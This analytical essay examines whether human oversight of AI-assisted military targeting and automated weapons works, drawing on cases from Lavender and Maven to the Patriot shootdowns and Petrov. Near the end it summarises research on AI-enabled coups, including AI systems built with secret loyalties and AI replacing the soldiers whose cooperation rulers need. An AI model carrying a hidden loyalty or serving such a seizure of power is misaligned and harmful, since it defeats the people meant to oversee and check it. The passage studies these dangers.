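According to press accounts, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender early in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Most of what the public knows comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, for instance in how they used their phones. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and said its systems were tools to help analysts cross-check information.

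According to those sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred people and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. It then let officers act on the system's output without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the description of the staff as a "rubber stamp" and links the errors to the high number of civilian casualties.

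If this is accurate, the officers knew the error rate but had no way to tell which tenth of the names was wrong. The check on sex could catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people wrongly marked were women. An officer who rejected only the women would reject 5 per cent of the wrong names (*h*) and almost none of the correct ones (*f*). The check would therefore pass the test in the formula, but 95 of every 100 wrong names would still go through.

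Officers who did not open the intelligence file could not see, for example, that a militant's phone had passed to someone else. They may also not have known what the system was trained to detect. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A system trained on such data can mark a rescue worker without malfunctioning. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, the true error rate was above 10 per cent.

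An officer could have understood this without knowing the mathematics, from one sentence about who was labelled an operative in the training data. But that sentence would have been of little use to an officer with only 20 seconds for the check. Better knowledge raises *h* only if the officer has time to act on it and permission to say no. Outsiders cannot establish how many of the people killed were wrongly marked, or how typical the 20-second check was.

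### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, and some counts reach 175. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives these figures. Bloomberg relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review.

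The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to an assessment by the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless labelled the building a military target when it passed the record to Central Command, which ran the war. One US official told The Intercept (2026) that the command had attacked using "long outdated coordinates".

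Erfan writes that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main military database. So the Pentagon already held the correct information, and anyone with a recent commercial satellite picture could have found it in minutes. A simple check would have had a very high *h* and a very low *f* for this kind of error, since few naval bases have playground markings. The checker needed to know how old the record was, and understanding how an image-recognition network works would have made no difference.

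Some Central Command staff did misunderstand one thing about the software. They expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The staff needed to know only that the system displays what agencies have put into it and does not check whether that is still true. Their mistake resembles the one on Guam, where people knew that the B-2's sensors got wet but not what else relied on them.

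Maven cannot fully explain what happened. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no such official reviewed the site. There were more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, but preparing and vetting target lists, which used to take hours, now took minutes. According to Σγούρδου (2026), in HuffPost Greece, CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If so, ignorance was only part of the cause, because some of them knew of the general problem and went ahead.

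The title of Erfan's article makes a stronger claim than its text, which lists reliance on AI as one cause among several. The public still does not know whether an algorithm selected or ranked the school as a target, or whether Maven only displayed an incorrect Defense Intelligence Agency record. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

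### What Palantir changed in Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for facts that would rule the target out, and flag errors that human reviewers missed. This addresses the right problem, and software can compare thousands of records with recent pictures faster than any staff could. But it can only compare records it has access to. It would still miss a note like the one from 2019 if the note were stored in a separate system, though it might find the playground by searching recent satellite pictures.

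A second check can also weaken the first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the staff catch 6, leaving 4. If the software then catches half of those, 2 get through. But if the staff relax because the software will check again, and catch only 2, then 8 reach the software and 4 get through, as many as when the staff checked alone. Central Command's staff had already counted on a function that Maven did not have. Now that it has one, they need to know which records it searches and how often it misses an error, so that they don't misplace their trust again.

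### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. The report was false, and one of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

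ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of how the report came about:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report.
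4. The report circulated through the military, whose decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable.

The analyst who wrote the report and the people who received it lacked different knowledge. The recipients did not know that the central claim came from a chatbot. The report used the standard format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, but nobody had done so. Because the report did not mention the chatbot, the recipients could not have allowed for typical chatbot errors, even if they understood how language models work.

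The analyst knew about the chatbot but apparently accepted its answer without checking it against the manifest. Even a rough understanding of language models would have been enough to prompt that check, because they can produce confident, well-written statements that their sources do not support. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

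Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. The term fits the analyst better than the officers who prepared to board the ship, since they trusted what looked like a colleague's report. Training people to distrust machines doesn't help a reader who doesn't know a machine was involved, but labeling each claim and linking it to the original document would. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that CNN found no single standard in the military for verifying what AI produces.

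The story rests on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what led officials to take a second look. The last gap is the most frustrating, because this is the only one of the three cases in which a check worked. Officials stopped the boarding by examining the evidence behind the report, and they had time to do it because a ship takes hours to intercept.

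## Stopping the weapon or taking over from it

An operator who supervises a running weapon has far less time than the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. The operator may have a minute, or only a few seconds, to stop the weapon or take over its task before it hits the wrong thing. Being able to override the weapon helps little if the operator doesn't know when or how to do it.

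### What an operator has to do to intervene

Suppose an automatic gun that protects a base from drones swings towards a friendly helicopter. Before it fires, the operator has to:

1. Notice that something is wrong. This takes behavioural knowledge, because someone who has never seen the gun work normally cannot tell that it is behaving oddly.
2. Work out what is wrong. The gun may have mistaken the helicopter for a drone, or it may be tracking a real drone behind the helicopter. A working model helps the operator think of both possibilities and know where to look.
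3. Choose an action, such as blocking fire at this one target, taking manual control or cutting the power. A working model helps here too, because cutting the power would also leave the base open to real drones.
4. Carry out the action in time. This takes procedural knowledge, and enough practice to find the switch without searching for it.

A good procedure can save the operator from having to diagnose the fault and choose a response, because someone else has already worked out which action suits which symptom. Procedures are therefore fast, and people can follow them without understanding the machine. But they fail if they don't cover the symptom, if it resembles the symptom of a different fault, or if the prescribed action doesn't have its usual effect. The operator then has to work out alone what is wrong and what to do about it.

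### An experiment with an unfamiliar device

Research for the US Navy measured how much it helps to know how a device works. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to flash one of the lights on a panel by operating its switches and buttons. There were ten procedures, two for when everything worked and eight for when some part had failed.

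Half the volunteers learned only the procedures, by rote. The others first learned that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship in *Star Trek*. They studied a diagram in which power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers, and had to pass a quiz on it. Then they learned the same procedures the same way as the first group.

| | Learned by rote | Also learned how it worked |
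|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 79% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Share of possible short cuts taken after a week | 16% | 48% |

Learning about the device took 19 minutes on average and saved just under 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so it made the course longer overall. The benefit came later, in better memory and faster operation.

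Faults remained difficult for both groups. After a week, the rote group got the normal procedures right about 91 per cent of the time but averaged only 51 per cent on the eight faults. The group that knew how the device worked scored 98 per cent on the normal procedures and 59 per cent on the faults. Their knowledge also led them more often to conclude that the device could not work and give up without pressing the firing button, when pressing it would have made the light flash.

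In a second experiment, ten new volunteers had to discover the procedures by themselves. The five who knew how the device worked needed an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, and the shortest route took 7. Four of the other five started with a different setting, which required only 5 actions, but they needed 26. With practice, the two groups became equally efficient. The volunteers could learn to work a panel of lights by trial and error, but an operator cannot find out that way which button stops a missile.

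### Which facts about the device helped

Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested which parts of the explanation had helped. Thirty volunteers had to work out how to operate the device in ten situations, some with faults. Those who had learned how the controls and lights connected to the parts inside needed 6.3 actions per situation, whether or not they had also heard the *Star Trek* story. Volunteers who had read only about the invented physics of phasers needed 17.7 actions, and those who had learned nothing about the device's inner workings needed 24.3. The difference between these last two figures could have been due to chance.

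The useful facts were therefore which parts were connected and that power flowed along the connections. The technicians on Guam did not realise one such fact, that the B-2's flight computers used the same sensors as the altimeter.

Operators can learn such facts even about a weapon that contains an opaque network. A diagram can show which sensors feed the network, what the weapon does if one fails, and which switch prevents a launch rather than just clearing the screen. A lecture on how training adjusts the network's weights would probably help about as little as the physics of phasers did.

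But the panel was a simple device, and the volunteers were not under fire. The panel's faults also came from broken parts, whereas a neural network can mistake a tractor for a tank when every part is working and the indicators show no fault. An operator could not predict that mistake from a wiring diagram.

### The destroyer that had not lost its steering

Sailors on the American destroyer USS John S. McCain lacked this basic knowledge of what was connected to what. On 21 August 2017 the ship was overtaking a tanker near Singapore when the helmsman thought the steering had failed. The destroyer turned into the tanker's path and the ships collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a summary by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

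The steering worked throughout. A sailor moving engine control to a neighbouring station had accidentally moved the steering too. When the order came to slow down, the sailor at that station slowed only the left propeller, because the two throttles were not linked, and this made the ship turn faster.

In findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the investigators concluded that pressing an emergency override button would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. Nobody pressed it, although the crew had time to. They had about three minutes, and could still have avoided the tanker 30 seconds before impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’*.

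The crew did not know the procedure to follow when the steering seemed to fail, and did not think to check whether another station had control of it. The US Navy found that nobody on the bridge team, including the commanding officer, was properly trained to use the console in such an emergency. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

Poor design made this ignorance more dangerous. The investigators concluded that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The crew was also steering in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. Several sailors were badly short of sleep. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls,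 Professional Mariner reported. Better controls can reduce what a tired sailor has to remember, but the crew still needs to know which station is steering the ship.

### The software that pilots had not heard of

Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX airliner and left it out of the pilots' manual. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash were fighting MCAS without knowing it existed. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

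On 29 October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they used an existing procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself, switched off the electric motor that moved it, and landed safely. Pilots can therefore survive a fault they don't understand, provided they recognise which procedure applies.

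MCAS made a runaway stabiliser hard to recognise because the procedure described continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser, paused and started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. Pilots who reasoned from a sound understanding of the older aircraft would have reached the wrong conclusion.

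After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed part of it and switched off the motor. By then the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

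The second crash shows that the missing manual entry is only part of the explanation. Boeing's design allowed one faulty sensor to trigger MCAS repeatedly. The same sensor set off a false stall warning that shook the control column, and an alert meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. American investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, but had not tested them with all these alarms sounding at once. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, so pilots no longer have to diagnose that fault within seconds.

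### The Patriot crews of 2003

Armed forces have had similar problems with weapons that select targets automatically. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the first of these happened. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in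 self-defence.

The crew did not know that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier tests had shown this. Operator training did not cover it. The Army drilled crews in routines and taught them to react quickly and trust the system, so they had no reason to doubt the symbol.

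Besides knowing that the system made mistakes, the crew needed an idea of how likely a real missile was. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of war, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, yet these made up two of their 11 engagements. The same arithmetic made most of the detector's flags wrong in the district with few military vehicles.

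The Patriot's designers had made its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles very broad, to cover missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Patriot unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the unit had to relay messages through a neighbouring unit and saw less of the surrounding air traffic. It also lacked the codes for one of the two main ways of identifying friendly aircraft.

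The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute, while Hawley says it had less than 10 seconds. A crew that knew about the misclassifications might have used a minute to call the neighbouring unit or watch the track a little longer, but in 10 seconds it could have done little more than follow its training.

Hawley recommended that the Army build crews' mental models of the system instead of relying on rote drills. But training fell short again when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. Crews completed the scheduled training events without reaching the required standard, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft still occurred in the exercises. Hawley traces these problems to developers, trainers and commanders who had added automation over many years without working out what operators would still have to do.

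### When supervision becomes empty

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that operators across air defence went from controlling the weapon to watching it as designers automated more tasks. They catalogued 28 systems and studied four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. The operators' remaining role was small but extremely difficult, because they had to notice the rare case in which the machine was wrong, understand why and act within seconds. They also got less practice at the tasks they might have to take over.

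A person can have a veto in such a system and still have almost no control. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic-missile defences may fire lethally. Bode and Watts quote Hawley's view that the rule can require little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This is close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, except that the air-defence operator may only have to refrain from using the veto.

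For real control over a particular attack, Bode and Watts set three conditions in addition to the ability to stop it:

- The operator understands how the system selects targets and where it is known to fail.
- The operator understands the surrounding situation.
- The operator can question the machine's decision instead of simply trusting it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions. Training alone may not restore control, because an operator who knows about the misclassifications may still lack a picture of the air traffic, or may have both but too little time to compare them. Bode and Watts regard rigorous training as necessary but not sufficient.

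Their argument is strongest for the Patriot and weaker for air defence in general. They chose systems that had failed disastrously, so their examples cannot show how often supervisors stop a bad attack. They also couldn't establish whether the Iranian system that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was firing automatically, though they thought manual mode was more likely. The operator reportedly had about ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach headquarters. Lack of time and information can ruin a human's decision even when the human is firing the weapon.

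Distrust of the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crew had disregarded correct data from their instruments about the plane's flight, so teaching them to doubt the system would not have saved the passengers.

### When nobody can intervene in time

Defenders of automatic weapons reply that some attacks come too fast for a person to supervise each shot. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system. On this view, requiring real supervision of every shot would leave ships and cities undefended.

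How far knowledge can help depends on the time available. Suppose a missile flies at 900 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 18 kilometres away. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If the ship has to fire at least 8 seconds before impact, the supervisor has 12 seconds in which to stop a mistaken launch:

| | Poorly trained supervisor | Well-trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
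| Work out what | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Choose an action | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Carry it out | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 14 seconds | 10 seconds |

Here the supervisor needs a better understanding of how the weapon works to use the veto effectively. But if six possible missiles appear at once, the supervisor has 2 seconds for each, and no training will make that enough. More knowledge solves the problem only when operators already have almost enough time to decide.

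Beyond that point, people have to control the weapon before the attack, by limiting where, when and against what it may fire. Bode and Watts object that air defences already operate under such limits and still shoot down airliners and friendly aircraft. The Patriot's classification criteria, for example, were set in advance and were too broad. With advance control, it is the people who set the criteria and choose when to switch on automatic fire who must know which objects the system misclassifies as missiles and how many friendly aircraft will be flying nearby.

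Some measures taken in advance work even if the crew knows very little. The British inquiry noted that planners had set the Tornado's route home without considering where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such a corridor gives a pilot some protection from a crew that misunderstands its screen, as long as the crew's orders or the software prevent firing into the corridor.

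Putting a human decision back into each engagement can also make a weapon too slow to respond. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from an Air Force authority to fire. Hawley, whom Bode and Watts quote, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves so little time. A commander might instead require approval while the sky is full of friendly aircraft and allow automatic fire when a large missile attack is expected. But if the attack comes as a surprise, the crew may still need approval when the first missiles arrive.

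## Refusing an order

An operator who has no time to override a running weapon may still be able to refuse to switch it on. Military law in many countries requires soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders. That duty has little effect when soldiers cannot tell what carrying out an order would do, or when their refusal would not stop the attack.

### Kant's objection to hired soldiers

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant included the eventual disappearance of standing armies among his conditions for lasting peace between states. His main argument was that an army always ready for war alarms neighbouring states, which enlarge their own armies until a government has a motive to attack to end the expense. He added that paying men to kill or be killed seems to mean using them as "mere machines and tools in the hand of another" (the state). He had no such objection to citizens who train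 voluntarily from time to time to defend their country.

Kant's complaint does not depend on how well soldiers understand their weapons. A hired gunner who could cast a cannon would still be a tool, and a citizen volunteer who knew only how to load one would not. People who fear that AI will turn soldiers into tools usually mean something else, and they often run three claims together:

- Soldiers serve without informed agreement, because they don't know what they are helping to do.
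- Soldiers lose the skill of moral judgement, because machines make the decisions that used to exercise it.
- Soldiers can no longer act as a check on their commanders, either because they can't tell when to refuse or because the commanders don't need them.

### Serving a plan one does not know

One objection to the claim about informed agreement is that soldiers have always carried out plans they did not know. Commanders have good reasons to keep plans secret, and the Hiroshima crew trained in Utah without learning what they would drop. If ignorance of the plan makes a soldier a tool, nearly every soldier in history was one, and AI changes little.

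But soldiers who don't know the purpose of an order can still know what it tells them to do. A rifleman ordered to fire into a crowd can see that it is a crowd. The operator of an AI-guided weapon may not know even that much. Suppose a unit guards a government district with armed drones, and headquarters tells the operator to load "profile 7" and switch on automatic fire until midnight. Profile 7 matches any group of more than 20 people walking together, and a protest march will pass at eight o'clock. An operator who knows what triggers the drones will recognise this as an order to shoot demonstrators, but one who knows only how to load a profile will think it is routine.

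To recognise the order, the operator needs to know what sets the weapon off and roughly who will be there. Similarly, a patient agreeing to surgery needs to know what the surgeon will remove and what could go wrong, but not how to stitch a wound. But someone can understand an order without freely agreeing to it. A conscript who knows exactly what profile 7 does, but faces prison for refusing to load it, has not freely agreed.

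### Losing the practice of judging

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known case that automation could cause soldiers to lose their moral skill, which she calls "moral deskilling". She starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by repeatedly acting that way, at first with guidance from someone who already is. On this view, soldiers develop restraint by deciding when to hold their fire and learning from their mistakes. If machines make these decisions instead, soldiers lose that practice, much as factory machinists did when automatic tools took over their work.

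Keeping a human on the loop would not preserve the skill needed to overrule a machine. Vallor argues that people are fit to overrule a decision only if they have made many decisions of the same kind. She imagines a program that defends government networks and needs a supervisor's approval for each counterattack. If people no longer make such decisions themselves, no future supervisor will have learned how to make them. The supervisor of a drone swarm might have hundreds of machines to watch and less discretion than an air traffic controller.

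Technical training does not give operators experience in judging targets. An operator could understand a targeting network thoroughly without ever having had to decide whether a man with a shovel was digging a ditch or burying a bomb.

Vallor considers the objection that soldiers already decide in a hurry, so there may be little reflection to lose. She replies that skill matters most when time is short, because an experienced person quickly sees what a beginner would have to work out. Other critics expect machines to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Their objection is harder to answer, and a family living near the front might reasonably prefer the machines. Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count in the machines' favour, but thinks it would still be a loss if soldiers no longer knew how to fight with restraint.

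Vallor's argument is a prediction, and she offers no measurements of soldiers' judgement before and after automation. She treats whether a given technology deskills people as an empirical question, and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding tasks. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she gave more attention to the possibility that technology could improve moral skills, though she thought market and cultural forces were not pushing that way. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is gloomier and expects autonomous weapons to make armed forces slack and, over a longer period, weaken their ethics.

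Vallor doubts that ethics courses could make up for lost practice, or that simulators could reproduce the gravity of a real decision. She would restrict automation to tasks where human judgement is consistently and seriously inadequate. In other tasks, AI could highlight morally important features of the battlefield for soldiers, who would still decide for themselves. Under this rule, automation might be justified for stopping incoming missiles but would be much harder to justify for choosing which buildings to bomb.

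The moral skill of armed forces also depends partly on how they are organised. Lawyers and civilian-harm officers are there to raise objections that a busy analyst might miss or prefer not to raise. The Pentagon lost some of that skill, without automating anyone's moral judgement, when it cut Central Command's civilian-harm team.

### What the system leaves for the operator to decide

Even operators with well-practised judgement may have little room to use it. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes the operator as one element in a system of sensors, software and other people, and argues that this system shapes what the operator notices and considers. She rejects the idea that a weapon is simply a tool. She quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in the 1950s about organisations that use people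 as "cogs and levers and rods".

Schwarz takes her standard for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Moral agents must see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee the likely results of their actions, and reach decisions through their own reasoning without undue influence. She argues that AI-supported weapons make this difficult because they are opaque and leave little time for reflection. Their fast advice also encourages quick, automatic thinking, in which people suppress doubts and ignore missing evidence.

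Schwarz gives the example of ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles. The Army wanted crews to find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they could by hand. The software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The operator can reject every item, but the list has already framed the decision. It may show a vehicle without showing that the people beside it are trying to surrender. Schwarz thinks this matters because people can show mercy even when nothing in their instructions suggests it.

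*Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece from Stanford FSI, argues that if a decision-support system determines which options a person sees, it may steer them towards a choice they would not have made on their own. It adds that if the person relies on exactly the same inputs as the machine, their oversight may be an illusion.

Schwarz's argument is more convincing about which way these systems push their operators than about whether control is possible at all. She acknowledges that technologically advanced armed forces have always embedded people in systems like these, so AI makes an old problem worse. Armed forces can also relieve some of the pressure by giving operators more time or a separate source of information. Teaching operators how the software works addresses only its opacity, and does not fully resolve it.

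### What Stanislav Petrov knew

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rejected a machine's warning of nuclear war. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the light of missile engines.

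In interviews, including with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt:

- He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- The signal had apparently passed nearly 30 levels of checks, which seemed doubtful to him in the circumstances.
- Radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles.

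Petrov did not know that sunlight had caused the false alarm, so he had no case explanation and relied on other kinds of knowledge. He later described his confidence as about fifty-fifty. Any officer who had thought about nuclear war could have found an attack of only five missiles odd. His distrust of the new satellites was behavioural knowledge, and his doubts about the checks came from a working model of how a signal moved through the system. The radar operators gave him evidence independent of the satellites.

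Petrov said the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings and treated the radar operators as a support service. An operator with only procedural knowledge would therefore probably have reported an attack. That operator might still have wondered about the five missiles, but would have had trouble acting on that doubt without knowing that the system could be wrong.

Suppose that only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show about that many. A warning of five missiles then multiplies the odds of a malfunction over an attack by 25. An officer who had thought the two equally likely when the siren sounded would now put the odds at 25 to 1 in favour of a malfunction. But an officer who had thought an attack 1,000 times more likely, because the machine supposedly never failed, would still think an attack 40 times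 more likely. Both officers apply the same insight about strategy, but they reach opposite conclusions because they hold different beliefs about how often the system errs.

Petrov's decision not to raise the alarm depended on more than his knowledge. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed they would have raised it. An officer may have strong reasons to doubt a warning and still find it safer to follow the protocol.

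The Petrov case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Petrov did not refuse an order to fire, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched missiles if he had reported an attack. People also remember him because he was right. An equally sceptical officer during a real attack would have been disastrously wrong from the Soviet point of view. Petrov also had minutes to think about one alarm, while the user of a targeting system may have to review hundreds of recommendations in a shift.

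*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a more recent case. In August 2009, Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had trained judgement and no machine to defer to, but all his information agreed. He thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, though he still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. An independent source of information can help an operator who may have to refuse an order more than further training on the main source.

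### Why rulers have needed soldiers to cooperate

Petrov could make a difference because the Soviet system needed an officer at his desk. Rulers who want to use force against their own people have also needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in.

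Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. Even dictators, they point out, now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, they describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to those leaders alone. In an armed force, these could be drones and robots that obey one person.
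- Someone who builds an AI system could give it a secret loyalty. The armed forces might then deploy it widely without knowing whom it really served.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI and use it to plan and carry out a seizure of power.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. He fears that autonomous weapons will leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also lists democratic governments and AI companies as dangers. He still wants democracies to have these weapons.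 In January he noted that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous.

How much the number of people matters is easy to show with a simplified model. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if everyone it depends on cooperates, and each of them decides independently:

| People whose cooperation the order needs | Chance of success if each has a 3% chance of refusing | Chance of success if each has a 10% chance of refusing |
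|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 54% | 12% |
| 3 | 91% | 73% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Even a small willingness to refuse gives strong protection when an order needs a hundred people, but very little when it needs three. Soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch what their comrades do, and a government can often replace those who refuse, as happened with Xu. Both facts weaken this protection in large armies too, but they don't make small ones safer, since a leader can pick three loyal people far more easily than a hundred.

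### Whether wider understanding would restore the check

In this model, better knowledge can raise each person's chance of refusing. Some people, like the operator who loads profile 7, obey an unlawful order because they do not realise it is unlawful. If teaching operators what triggers the weapon raised each one's chance of refusing from 3 to 10 per cent, an order that needed 20 of them would succeed about one time in eight instead of about one in two. This is a good reason for an armed force that still relies on many operators to teach them more than which buttons to press.

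With three people, the same teaching only lowers the chance of success from 91 to 73 per cent. Each of the three would have to refuse about 63 per cent of the time to lower it to 5 per cent, which is the chance when a hundred people each refuse 3 per cent of the time. A leader planning a coup would choose people less willing to refuse than that. If the leader needs no one else's cooperation, the soldiers' understanding makes no difference, because no one gives them an order they could refuse.

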